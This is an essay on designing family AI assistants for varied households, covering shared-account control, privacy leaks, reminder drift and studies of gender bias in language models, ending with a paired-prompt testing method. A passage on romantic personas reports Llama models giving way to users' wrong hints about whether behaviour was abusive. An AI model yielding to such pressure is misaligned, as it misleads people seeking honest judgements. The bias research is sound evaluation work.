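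Maya alternates weeks between her divorced parents, Nina and Owen. An assistant told to "remind Mum about the PE kit" reminds Nina every week, even when Maya and the kit are at Owen's. Nina then has to message Owen, which leaves her managing her ex-husband. "Remind whoever has Maya on Wednesday night" sends the reminder to the right parent. Some tasks shouldn't alternate, though. If responsibility for booking the dentist switches every Friday, each parent can assume that the other has done it, so one of them should keep that task all year.

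Maya's parents, Nina and Owen, can each have a separate household account, with Maya's timetable, medicines and school messages linked to both so that neither parent owns her record. Owen can see that Maya has had her antibiotic but not that Nina was out on Saturday. Half of the children in England and Wales with a second parental address live within five kilometres of it, according to the Office for National Statistics, so many families can fetch a forgotten kit from the other home. The assistant should ask the parent Maya is staying with before it asks the other for help.

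Leo has two mothers and calls one of them "Mum", but other people may use the word for either. An assistant that allows only one mother may choose the one who created the account, or the one who gave birth, and treat the other as a guest. If it sends everything to both, each may think the other has packed the bag. When Leo says, "Tell Mum I've finished," the assistant tells the mother he calls "Mum". When a school email says "Mum", the assistant reminds Hannah because she handles that task.

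The system may also put Daniel in the empty "Dad" box, and start sending him school reports or calling him "your dad" in front of Leo. Daniel's role is to visit on Sundays, so he needs to know the time of the visit and that Leo has a nut allergy. If the mothers later ask him to do a weekly school run, they can add that one task. They also decide how to talk to Leo about the donor, and the assistant shouldn't raise the subject before they do.

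For Ella, "remind Mum" may send a message to a woman who can't act on it. Hearing the speaker say "I'll tell your mum" may also upset a child whose mother is in prison or has died. Ella's mother is alive and rings on Sundays, so the record still lists her as "Mum" but gives her no daily tasks. The reminder is "Joe, Ella has PE tomorrow."

Families like Ella's are not rare. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) roughly estimated that 141,000 children in England and Wales were living in kinship care in 2021, raised by relatives with no parent in the home. Asian Voice's *Kinship care in England and Wales* (2023) reports that 59.2% of these children lived with at least one grandparent in the smaller households the ONS could analyse.

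Many such carers have no formal status. Rhode Island KIDS COUNT (2026), an American children's policy organisation, notes that many grandparents have informal custody and often receive fewer services than traditional foster parents. An assistant that requires users to be a "parent or legal guardian" before it will track an inhaler would turn away some of the people who most need help. A better assistant can let Joe manage Ella's daily care and, when a hospital form needs a signature, tell him to check who may sign it.

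### When one member controls the rest

A good record still does harm if one person controls it. According to Google, only the family manager can remove members or delete the group. Apple tells organisers that they are "always in control" of what the group shares. Amazon says that when someone moves from a profile on a shared account to their own account, the shared account's holder chooses which data they can take.

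These powers are convenient for managing a six-year-old's tablet, but between adults they can help one partner dominate the other. Martens and colleagues argue that smart homes can concentrate power in whoever manages the devices, and point out that researchers often treat monitoring a partner as a form of violence rather than care. They also cite a study by Aagaard (2023) in which everyone who wanted control of the devices had it in many households. Most families may never have the problem, but a designer can't tell in advance which ones will.

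A relative's authority can also grow without anyone intending it. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a family that first trusts a relative to spot scams may later trust them with money in general. If Carla helps Joe with a suspicious text, the assistant shouldn't take that as permission to show her his bank balance.

For a caring assistant, paying the bill should give an adult no power over other adults. In practice:

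- each adult can leave at once, without approval or a waiting period, and take their own data with them;
- a change to what someone may see or do takes effect only after that person has had notice of it;
- location sharing between adults starts switched off and ends on a set date;
- two adults have to agree before removing a third who has daily care of a child.

The last rule needs an exception for emergencies, because a violent parent could otherwise block their own removal. Notices can also be dangerous. An alert that someone has switched off location sharing could reveal to a controlling partner that they are preparing to leave. The assistant can notify people when others gain access to their information, but send no alert when they withdraw that access.

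### Leaks between members

Ordinary sharing can expose a secret even when nobody means harm. Amazon says on its help page that members of a Family can see each other's future purchases, unless the buyer marks an order as private or has switched off sharing. Gift orders stay hidden, but a pregnancy test or a book about divorce could appear in a partner's list with the buyer's name beside it. On its introductory page, however, Amazon tells adults that they can't see one another's orders if they use their own accounts, so a customer who had read only that page could be surprised to find their purchases visible.

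Speakers can also expose private information, because linked Alexa devices give notifications from all the accounts. According to Amazon, these stop only if every member turns them off, so one person's privacy depends on everyone else's cooperation. It would be safer if any member could silence their own notifications on every shared device.

An assistant that runs on a language model can also reveal private information without repeating it. Suppose Hannah has told it that she sees a therapist on Tuesdays, and Priya asks whether Hannah could collect Leo that day. If the assistant replies, "She has an appointment she'd rather not discuss," Priya learns that Hannah is keeping something private. The code should give the model only the entries that Priya may see, which in this case show that Hannah is busy until six. Telling the model to be discreet isn't enough, for the same reason that Tomasz's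 quiet hours belong in code.

Even if a kitchen speaker recognises who spoke, it can't reliably detect who else is listening. It should send private reminders to a phone, without announcing aloud that it has sent them.

### Reminders that drift to one person

The most likely failure in an ordinary, well-meaning home is slower. Sam and Alex, the parents of the baby who woke at 3 a.m., split 20 weekly tasks equally. The company wants tasks to get done, so when someone misses a reminder, the assistant passes the task to the other parent and keeps it there. Sam never misses one. Alex misses 10% each week. After *t* weeks, Alex's share of the tasks is on average

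0.5 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>

After 12 weeks, Alex's share is 14%, or about three tasks, and Sam has the other 17, even though Alex did nine tenths of what the assistant asked. An assistant that learns who responds fastest and asks that person first would produce this imbalance sooner. Neither rule mentions gender, but if mothers answer more of the reminders in most homes, either rule will move work to them. Both rules would automate a pattern that Wang and colleagues saw in homework help, where temporary fixes became lasting duties.

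Each handover should be temporary. If Alex misses the reminder to sterilise the bottles, Sam gets it that evening, and the reminder goes back to Alex the next week. The company should also stop judging the assistant only by how many tasks people complete, since sending everything to Sam would raise that figure.

To notice drift, the assistant can compare what each adult handled with what the record says they agreed to:

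drift = share of tasks handled − share of tasks agreed

In the example, Sam's share has drifted from the agreed split by 17 percentage points after four weeks and 36 after twelve. With a threshold of 15 points, the assistant would raise the drift after a month, while Alex still has six or seven tasks. Waiting for a second week above the threshold would keep it from raising a change caused by a single bout of flu. The assistant compares each family with its own agreement, so it won't question an 80 to 20 split if the couple agreed to it and are keeping to it.

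The assistant should also count the work of noticing what needs to be done, such as entering tasks and answering questions about the baby's appointments. Some work will never be recorded, such as an hour spent calming a frightened child, and the person who ticks off a task isn't always the one who did it. The figures can therefore help a household start discussing who does more, but they aren't reliable enough to settle the question.

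A detailed log of missed reminders could also do damage in a custody dispute. Nina and Owen's log might end up in front of a judge, and both might start ticking off tasks just to improve their record. The assistant can instead keep weekly totals without reasons and delete them after a few months.

The assistant's timing matters. A mother in Wang and colleagues' study said that when she was about to lose her temper, she wouldn't listen even to a real person. So the assistant might write to Sam and Alex together on a quiet Sunday: "Four of Alex's tasks have moved to Sam this month. Do you want to keep it that way?" If both say yes, it updates the record. If only Sam replies, it should leave the agreement as it was and ask Alex again, so that Sam doesn't take on the job of deciding for both of them.

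## What language models assume about mothers and fathers

When a household record doesn't list who books the dentist, a language model may guess, whatever voice the assistant has. Wren, whose voice is gender-ambiguous, could still advise Sam to ask an employer for shorter hours if Sam is a woman and for more money if Sam is a man. Sam would see only one of these suggestions, and either would sound sensible.

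Researchers can compare how a model treats mothers and fathers with a paired-prompt test, in which they send it two requests that differ in only one detail, such as the parent's gender. These tests now cover job offers, custody, infant care and quarrels between couples.

### Job advice for women and men

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked language models 86,000 times for advice on negotiating the terms of a job. The women and men in the requests had the same qualifications, and the requests didn't mention children or a wish to work less.

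The first study used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. Each request included the candidate's age, occupation and gender. Standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for women and men. But advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options. These figures don't show how often each subject came up. Mentions of childcare would split 80 to 20 whether it appeared in 40% of answers to women and 10% of answers to men, or in only 4% and 1%.

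Born and colleagues preregistered the second study, in which only the candidate's first name and pronouns signalled gender. Four models each received 20,000 requests to suggest a salary and rank 25 terms of employment by importance.

Born and colleagues report the rankings as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2.32 for remote work means, roughly, that the odds of it ranking above any given place on the list were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. If remote work were in the top ten on half of the men's lists, the odds for men would be 1 to 1. The odds for women would then be 2.32 to 1, so it would be in the top ten on 70% of their lists. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for other terms.

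| Term | Odds ratio (women to men) | Share of women's lists, if the term is in the top ten for half of men |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. The size of each difference is more informative than these counts, because even tiny differences are statistically significant with 80,000 requests, and moving one term up a list pushes others down.

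All four models also suggested higher salaries to men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues advise against quoting a single average across models, because it depends on how much weight each model gets.

To check whether the rankings followed a stereotype, the researchers had 500 American adults rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less important the models ranked it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models' advice therefore fits a household in which the man is the breadwinner and the woman arranges her work around the children.

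The names were all stereotypically White, and the requests were in English and about American jobs. Born and colleagues also tested only single requests with no follow-up. A real user might reply that she has no children, and the advice might change. They did not measure what people do with such advice, so its effect on pay or hours is unknown.

### Custody and infant care

Before paying for a lawyer, a parent going through a divorce may ask a chatbot what to expect. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a divorce case under Czech law and asked four models how to divide the children's time. In each variation, one parent had one of nine problems, ranging from depression or debt to violence against the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and collected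 2,494 usable answers.

The neutral version matters because the parents differ in more than their names. Eve, like Parent2, took parental leave, earns less and comes second in the text, and a model could favour her for any of these reasons. The last column below shows the gap between Adam and Eve minus the gap between Parent1 and Parent2, which is the part that depends on the names.

| Average share of time for the parent with the problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Eve's advantage due to names |
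|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 0 points |

Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral baseline, but in their figures Llama gave her slightly less. Llama's preference for Eve over Adam disappears when the baseline is subtracted.

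When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude Haiku gave her 67% of their time on average, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for Parent2 in the same situation. This may partly be an error, with the model sometimes writing the two parents' shares in the wrong order. Eve also got 68% after violence against her partner and 60% after controlling the children's contacts, close to the 70% and 62% that the other parent got in the neutral version. The researchers generally didn't keep the full answers, so checking this would require repeating the test.

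Fathers did better in a few cases. Claude Haiku gave Adam 19% of the time if he injected drugs and Eve 5% if she did, though it also favoured Parent1 over Parent2 (19% against 10%). GPT-5 nano gave Adam slightly more time than Eve when the parent had moved the children to Prague without the other's consent (59% against 55%), as did Gemini when the parent drank heavily (23% against 21%). The differences for GPT-5 nano and Gemini could easily be due to chance, and Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests.

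Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that favours the mother may therefore be predicting what a judge would do. A father who asks about his chances in court needs that prediction. But if he asks what would be good for his children, the same answer would lower his expectations because of how little custody other fathers got.

In *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, Xiu and Sun (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to answer as a mother, a father or a "parent" and to rate their responsibility for 69 aspects of infant care, such as feeding and sleep, from 0 to 100. Mothers averaged 92.1, parents of unstated gender 90.8 and fathers 88.7. In the main comparison, fathers' ratings differed from neutral parents' by a statistically significant amount, but mothers' ratings did not. The study therefore gives clearer evidence that the models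 expected less of fathers, although its title emphasises mothers.

The gap is also small. If a couple divided the work in proportion to those scores, the mother would do 51% of it. More worryingly, the same models' answers to a questionnaire strongly favored gender equality, averaging 6.73 out of 7, and the questionnaire scores didn't explain the gap.

### When the carer is a man

Language models expect less care from men than from women even outside parenthood. Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, described characters who, for example, try to comfort someone who is crying, and asked whether each was more likely a man or a woman. In English stories where the character comforted or helped someone, six models answered "woman" about 43 percentage points more often than people did.

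Dai and colleagues then had models rank 16 careers for a high-school student. When an English prompt left the student's gender unknown, the models tended to rank caring jobs, such as nurse or kindergarten teacher, above jobs such as electrician or accountant. That tendency was stronger for a girl and reversed for a boy. On the study's log-odds scale, identifying the student as a boy in English shifted the ranking about two and a half times as far as identifying the student as a girl (2.62 against 1.02). In Chinese, the shift was somewhat larger for girls (1.73 against 1.47, calculated from the same analysis).

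Models also tend to be less forgiving of men. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour, and sent each to ten models, once from a man and once from a woman. In one, the user has spent the money a couple had set aside for their bees' winter sugar. In conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on male users more often than on female users, by 23 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The models also showed women more empathy for the same behaviour.

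Part of that gap may come from the partner's gender, because male users always had girlfriends and female users always had boyfriends. In public disputes, where only the user's gender changed, the gap was 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, also scored the replies, so any bias it has could have affected the scores. Someone might defend harsher replies to men on the grounds that a man who coerces his partner is more dangerous on average, but that argument hardly applies to the sugar case.

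The scenarios don't cover how parents treat their children. If the same pattern holds there, a father who admits that he shouted at the baby could get a lecture where a mother would get reassurance. He might then not admit it the next time, when he needs help more.

Other tests of couples' disputes show the same tendency. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) had 13 older models decide who was right in 29 disagreements between spouses about matters such as childcare, chores and money. All 13 favoured people with women's names over those with men's names. GPT-4o's score is equivalent to siding with the woman in about 60% of disputes between a woman and a man.

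In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents and then swapped the genders. The models more often chose the woman as the better parent for primary custody and more often found the man at fault in a relationship dispute. Across all decisions with a desirable outcome, they picked women 56.4% of the time. They also picked whoever came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender.

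A model that gives a mother more of the children's time also gives her more of the work, so these results don't simply favour women. They do disadvantage a father who wants half the week. Levy and colleagues found that models sided more often with the partner in the traditionally female role, and suggest that the models treat relationships as women's domain.

### Families the tests leave out

Nearly all of this research concerns one mother and one father, or a single user with no family. Levy and colleagues included couples with two women's names or two men's names, but mainly as a baseline. A model can't choose between Emma and Olivia by gender, so any preference shows the effect of the order of the names or of the story. The comparison doesn't show whether a model would treat Priya and Hannah as equal parents or pick one as the "real" mother.

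*Safe but scripted* compares 120 stories that four models wrote about male, female and mixed couples. The stories are about everyday romance, so they don't show how the models would divide childcare between parents.

The closest evidence on single parents comes from *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), which examined what models wrote in South Asian languages about people of different religions, genders and marital statuses. The texts linked motherhood with domestic work, and fatherhood with pressure and aggression. Divorced and widowed women appeared with the word "household" rather than "family". A widow who asks for help with a school form might never notice these patterns of vocabulary, but they suggest that a test using only married mothers would miss differences linked to marital status.

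Extended families need separate tests, because relatives can be a burden as well as a help. Sharmin and Ratna (2026), in *Beyond Judgment*, surveyed 107 pregnant women and mothers about using chatbots. The 31 who lived in joint families, with other relatives, cared more about not being judged by a chatbot than the other women did. An assistant that assumes a grandmother's help is always welcome could send a mother back to the person whose criticism she was avoiding.

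Nobody appears to have tested whether a model advising two fathers on negotiating new jobs would mention parental leave to both or to neither. It is also unclear whether a model would treat Ella's grandfather, Joe, as the person in charge or keep telling him to check with her mother.

### Where the assumptions come from

Models learn much of what they know about families from human-written text, which is full of devoted mothers and distant fathers. In the model-written stories that *Insidious by Design* (2026) analyses, fathers are stoic, smell of engine oil and spend their time "in the shed", while mothers cry, hug people and explain what the story means. Official documents can carry similar patterns. According to UNSW's *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, the language of more than 2,500 Australian custody and parenting judgments reflects long-standing gender biases. Models may well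 have learned from such documents.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) offers limited but more direct evidence. It compares eight models' answers about who performs 22 household roles and other tasks with who performs them in media the models generated in local languages. In the generated media, 15 of the tasks shifted towards men. But one model, UlizaLlama3, which its developers had trained further on maternal health material, shifted towards women on two domestic roles.

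In the same study, the models did not always associate care with women, and the wording of a request can reverse the stereotype. When asked directly, the models on average associated cooking with women, but when they generated media, they associated it with men. Playing with children was among the roles that shifted most strongly towards men.

Later training can change how often models write about women without changing which jobs they associate with women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates the heavy use of human feedback in training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male, the newer models' ranking matched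 people's stereotypes better than it matched labour statistics. Developers seem to have raised the share of women across occupations while leaving nurses more likely than mechanics to be women. The comparison with GPT-2 XL is only suggestive, because the newer models differ from it in many other ways.

Even a very small clue to a user's gender is enough to change a model's answers. Lucchetti, Cappelli, Buttery and colleagues (2026) changed only the endings of nouns and adjectives in Italian prompts, such as "-o" to "-a", and the models recommended science and technology subjects less often to students who wrote in the feminine. An Italian mother who types "sono stanca" ("I'm tired") reveals her gender in the last letter, so hiding names won't solve the problem. Removing the explicit gender field in Rozado's experiment, while leaving the names in place, only reduced the share of women chosen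 from 56.4% to 54.1%.

None of this shows which stage of training leads models to give different advice in response to a clue about gender. Born and colleagues suggest that models may favour the advice they predict a woman or a man will approve of, but their experiment can't confirm this.

### What many women want

One reasonable defence of the models is that their advice may predict what users want, because women may on average care more than men about flexible hours, and men more about pay. A mother of two might be glad that the advice mentions childcare before she has to, as a human adviser who knew her would.

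Born and colleagues answer that the models had only her name and pronoun. They applied a group average to someone who had stated no preference. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it is still discrimination when the average is correct. If 60% of women and 40% of men would put flexibility first, a model that infers this preference from gender will be wrong about 40% of each group. Asking one question would prevent most of those mistakes.

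The averages can also change. Born and colleagues cite research suggesting that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less once people can see the long-term cost in pay. A woman may ask for part-time work because she expects to do the childcare, and an adviser that starts from part-time work makes that expectation harder to question. Her husband may never hear that he could ask for parental leave.

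The defence is stronger when the user brings up gender than when she has only signed her name, which isn't a request to consider it. Someone who writes "I am a woman", as in Born and colleagues' first study, may want the model to take her gender into account, for instance by discussing how employers react to women who negotiate.

A user can't correct for the difference because she sees only her own advice, whereas an employer can compare the offers it has made to women and men. The benefits are also harmless in themselves, so a list that begins with parental leave doesn't look like discrimination the way a lower salary does.

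Asking also has drawbacks, because people lose patience with questions and someone negotiating for the first time may not know what she could ask for. A model can help by showing every candidate the same full list of things to negotiate and asking which matter most before it ranks them. Born and colleagues also mention that a company could use personalisation to push against the stereotype, for example by giving women more encouragement to ask for equity. But that would still be a guess based on gender, and it wouldn't suit a woman who wants a four-day week.

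A caring system usually does better to ask about a relevant fact than about gender. An assistant planning a new parent's first weeks should ask who gave birth, because recovery affects the plan. That question works for Priya and Hannah as well as for a married man and woman. If Sam gets a job offer, the assistant can list pay, hours, leave and childcare in random order and ask which matter to Sam. It can also ask whether Sam and Alex have agreed who will collect the baby, and it should ask Alex the same questions if Alex gets an offer.

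## Testing a system for gendered care before and after release

Published results can point to gender bias in the model a company buys, but they can't show that the finished product is free of it, because instructions, personas and household records all change what a model writes. The company should run a five-step paired-prompt test on the complete product before release and keep checking once families are using it.

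### Step 1: Write down what would count as a failure

"No gendered caregiving defaults" is too vague to test. The team needs specific statements about its own product, and it needs them before it sees any answers, because afterwards it is easy to decide that whatever turned up was acceptable. A family assistant might fail if:

- it tells mothers to do a childcare task more often than fathers in the same situation;
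- it gives fathers less detailed advice about a sick baby;
- Grace apologises more than Peter for the same mistake;
- it picks one of two mothers as the main parent when nobody has said that she is.

The team should also list the differences it will allow. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that take spoken requests and counted tailoring by gender as appropriate only when the user had asked for it. A home assistant can follow the same rule and still take account of facts such as who gave birth.

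The team also has to define "equal". *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model unbiased if it predicts each emotion equally often for women and men, partly because nobody has an objective distribution to compare it with. Paired prompts give a stronger reason to expect equal results, since both describe the same situation and a good answer to one is a good answer to the other. But an assistant that told every parent to give up work would pass this test, so the team also has to describe a good answer.

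The last decision is how large a difference has to be before it matters. The examples below use five percentage points.

### Step 2: Build the prompts

Suppose a user writes, "The nursery has rung to say Mia has a temperature. I'm in meetings until four. What should I do?" The team puts a different opening in front of this message each time.

| Household | User is a woman | User is a man | Gender unstated |
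|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman and man** | "I'm Mia's mum. Her dad is at work too." | "I'm Mia's dad. Her mum is at work too." | "I'm Mia's parent. Her other parent is at work too." |
| **Same-gender couple** | "I'm Mia's mum. Her other mum is at work too." | "I'm Mia's dad. Her other dad is at work too." | As above |
| **Lone parent** | "I'm Mia's mum and I'm on my own." | "I'm Mia's dad and I'm on my own." | "I'm Mia's parent and I'm on my own." |
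| **Grandparent** | "I'm Mia's gran. She lives with me." | "I'm Mia's grandad. She lives with me." | "I'm Mia's grandparent. She lives with me." |

That makes 11 different openings. Sending each to Grace, Peter and Wren gives 33 combinations.

Including same-gender couples makes the test inclusive and also helps separate the effect of the user's gender from that of the partner's. When a couple is a woman and a man, changing the user's gender also changes the partner's, as it did in Si and colleagues' test. Comparing a mother who has a husband with a mother who has a wife changes only the partner's gender. The unstated column is a baseline, like Parent1 and Parent2 in Harašta and colleagues' custody test.

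Test prompts should read like real messages from tired people. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that models used significantly different pronouns when the wording drew attention to gender or sounded like a test. The prompts should also include realistic detail. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details such as a company's name and culture to hiring prompts, differences of up to 12% appeared in interview rates. For a home assistant, the equivalent details are the household record, saved memories and the company's instructions.

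Each ready-made character needs its own test. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, collected 23,400 stories from six models and found that a persona's personality traits were associated with both the size and the direction of gender bias. A result for a gentle character named Grace may not hold for a blunt character with the same name. If the product accepts speech, testers should also use recordings of several women and men saying the same words.

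### Step 3: Choose what to count

For the nursery message, testers can record whether the assistant gives the task to the user, gives it to the partner, leaves the two of them to settle it, or asks a question before assigning it to anyone. Testers should not know which version of the prompt produced the answer.

Tone is harder to test. Raters can score warmth and sternness after someone removes the names and gendered words, but they should also count the concrete steps in each answer. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) cites research in which models gave people who sounded like patients or carers 17% more supportive language and 19% less specific knowledge than people who sounded like practitioners. A mother could likewise get more comfort and less information, which would look like an advantage if raters scored only warmth.

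Apologies are easy to count, and testers should count them both after the system makes a real mistake and after it is falsely accused of one, because only a real mistake calls for an apology.

Testers use a short script to check whether the assistant complies when insulted. The user asks to see a private entry in a partner's calendar, the assistant refuses, and the user calls it stupid and asks again. Testers record whether the assistant gives way, apologises or repeats the refusal. They use the same script for Grace, Peter and Wren.

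Sometimes a model refuses to answer. In Guey, Bougault and colleagues' *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time to choose between equally qualified job candidates. Scoring a refusal as the least biased answer would reward a model for not responding, while scoring it as neutral would treat a policy of refusing as a measurement of bias. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately.

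Another language model can do much of the scoring, but people need to check a sample of its scores. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) had a model grade replies to the question "Why are men obsessed with sports?" The model gave "They are competitive" 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. It gave a longer reply about historical, social and cultural causes 5, which counted as biased.

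### Step 4: Set the sample

Suppose the assistant tells fathers to fetch the child in 50% of answers, and the team wants to find out if the figure for mothers is 55%. The number of answers it needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means that if there were no real difference, the test would still report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that if the real difference is five points, the test will detect it 80% of the time. Each *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a yes-or-no answer varies by chance, and is largest at 50%. With the numbers filled in:

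*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

So the team needs about 1,560 answers to women and 1,560 to men. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 385 per group, and a 2.5-point difference about 6,260.

The women's column of the grid has 12 combinations, from four households and three personas. At 130 answers per combination, it needs 1,560 answers, as does the men's column. All 33 combinations need 4,290 answers, but a sample of that size can only detect a difference averaged over every kind of household. To find a five-point difference just among lone parents, the team needs 520 answers per combination, or 17,160 in all.

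The formula treats each answer as separate evidence, but if all 1,560 answers concern one phone call from a nursery, the result applies only to that call, not to the product as a whole. A much better test uses 130 different situations and sends each once in every combination. The team can then compare answers to the same situation in pairs, which usually detects a difference with somewhat fewer answers than the formula requires.

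### Step 5: Correct for many comparisons

Comparing women with men on four measures in four kinds of household takes 16 comparisons, and comparing Grace with Peter on each measure adds four. If there were no real differences and the 20 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Born and colleagues used for their 25 terms of employment. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must pass at 0.25%. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The team ranks its results from strongest to weakest and tests the strongest at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that doesn't pass.

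The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the team reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used Holm for its main questions and Benjamini-Hochberg for exploratory ones. A product team can do the same, using Holm for the failures it listed in step 1 and Benjamini-Hochberg for anything it thought of later.

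Stricter tests need more data. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% at a significance level of 0.25% takes about 3,000 answers per group, nearly twice as many as at the 5% level.

### What romantic roles did to five models

The team shouldn't assume it knows which persona will behave worse. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) gave five of Meta's models, three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3, the role of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They compared each with the same model without a role. In some versions the user also had a role, such as wife when the model played the husband. The study's three tasks all dealt with abusive or controlling relationships.

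In the first task, models assigned each word to one member of a pair, such as "Eric" and "Dianne". For submissiveness, the bias score was the share of Dianne's words that were submissive, plus the share of Eric's that were dominant, minus 1. If three quarters of each name's words fit the stereotype, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word fits the stereotype.

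In the second task, the user described an act such as getting upset because dinner wasn't ready, and the model chose an emotion. Grogan and colleagues compared the choices with common stereotypes, which link anger with men and sympathy with women.

The third task asked whether a situation was abusive (or controlling), while the user hinted at the right or the wrong answer. Accuracy without any hint cancels out of the scoring formula, which reduces to

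score = (accuracy gap between right and wrong hints, with a role) / (the same gap, without a role) − 1

If the wrong hint costs the model 20 points without a role and 30 points with one, the score is 0.5.

| Task | Where a gendered role raised the score | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Sorting words** | Abuse, especially psychological abuse, in Llama 3 70B; highest for female roles | Submissiveness: highest with no role, lowest for female roles |
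| **Choosing emotions** | Controlling acts: female roles chose more "female" emotions in most models, though the overall result was not significant | Abusive acts: female roles generally showed little increase, and sometimes a decrease |
| **Giving way to the user** | Llama 3, most of all for male roles judging controlling acts | Llama 2, which gave way less with a role than without |

In Llama 3, the boyfriend and husband roles were more compliant than the girlfriend and wife roles, which Grogan and colleagues had expected to be the most compliant. The male roles were least compliant when the user was also male. In Llama 3 70B, male roles also chose anger about abuse more often than female or neutral roles did. A company that tested only its female companion for submissiveness would have missed that its male companion was more submissive.

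These results have some weaknesses. Llama 2 13B left almost 90% of the abuse questions in the third task unanswered, and refused more often in female roles than in male ones, so its scores cover only the few questions it answered. The third score is a ratio, so a gap that grows from two points to three gets the same 0.5 as one that grows from 20 to 30. Most prompts ran only about three times, and companies have since replaced all five models, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a current companion will behave.

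### Tests that disagree, and what to use as a pass mark

A company that buys the model with the best score on a standard bias test may still need to do this work. Guey and colleagues ran ten such tests about gender and jobs on ten models. Eight of the tests clearly detected bias. On the other two, most models had learned to answer "unknown" or "equal" nearly every time.

But the eight tests didn't agree on which models were worse. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It came to 0.07, no better than chance. Adding six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart, didn't produce agreement either. This suggests the tests measure different things, though with so few models the researchers can't rule out weak agreement.

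Even the direction of the bias depended on the format. Models favoured women when they had to choose between two equal candidates, but followed traditional stereotypes when they wrote freely about people in various jobs. An assistant could divide chores fairly when a user asks it to choose and still write bedtime stories in which only mothers cook.

Berrayana and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared three methods on five models. Flan-T5-XL ranked first for gender when a language model judged the answers, and last when software measured their sentiment. They conclude that a model's rank means more than its absolute score. Guey and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust ranks, as well as scores, from any single test.

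A pass mark makes more sense for the failures the team defined itself. The team can require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within five percentage points of zero. This is better than requiring "no significant difference", because a small test can miss a real difference. With 1,560 answers per group and percentages near 50%, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed gap. An observed gap of one point passes, since the real gap is probably between −2.5 and 4.5. A gap of three points fails even though it isn't statistically significant, because the real gap could be 6.5.

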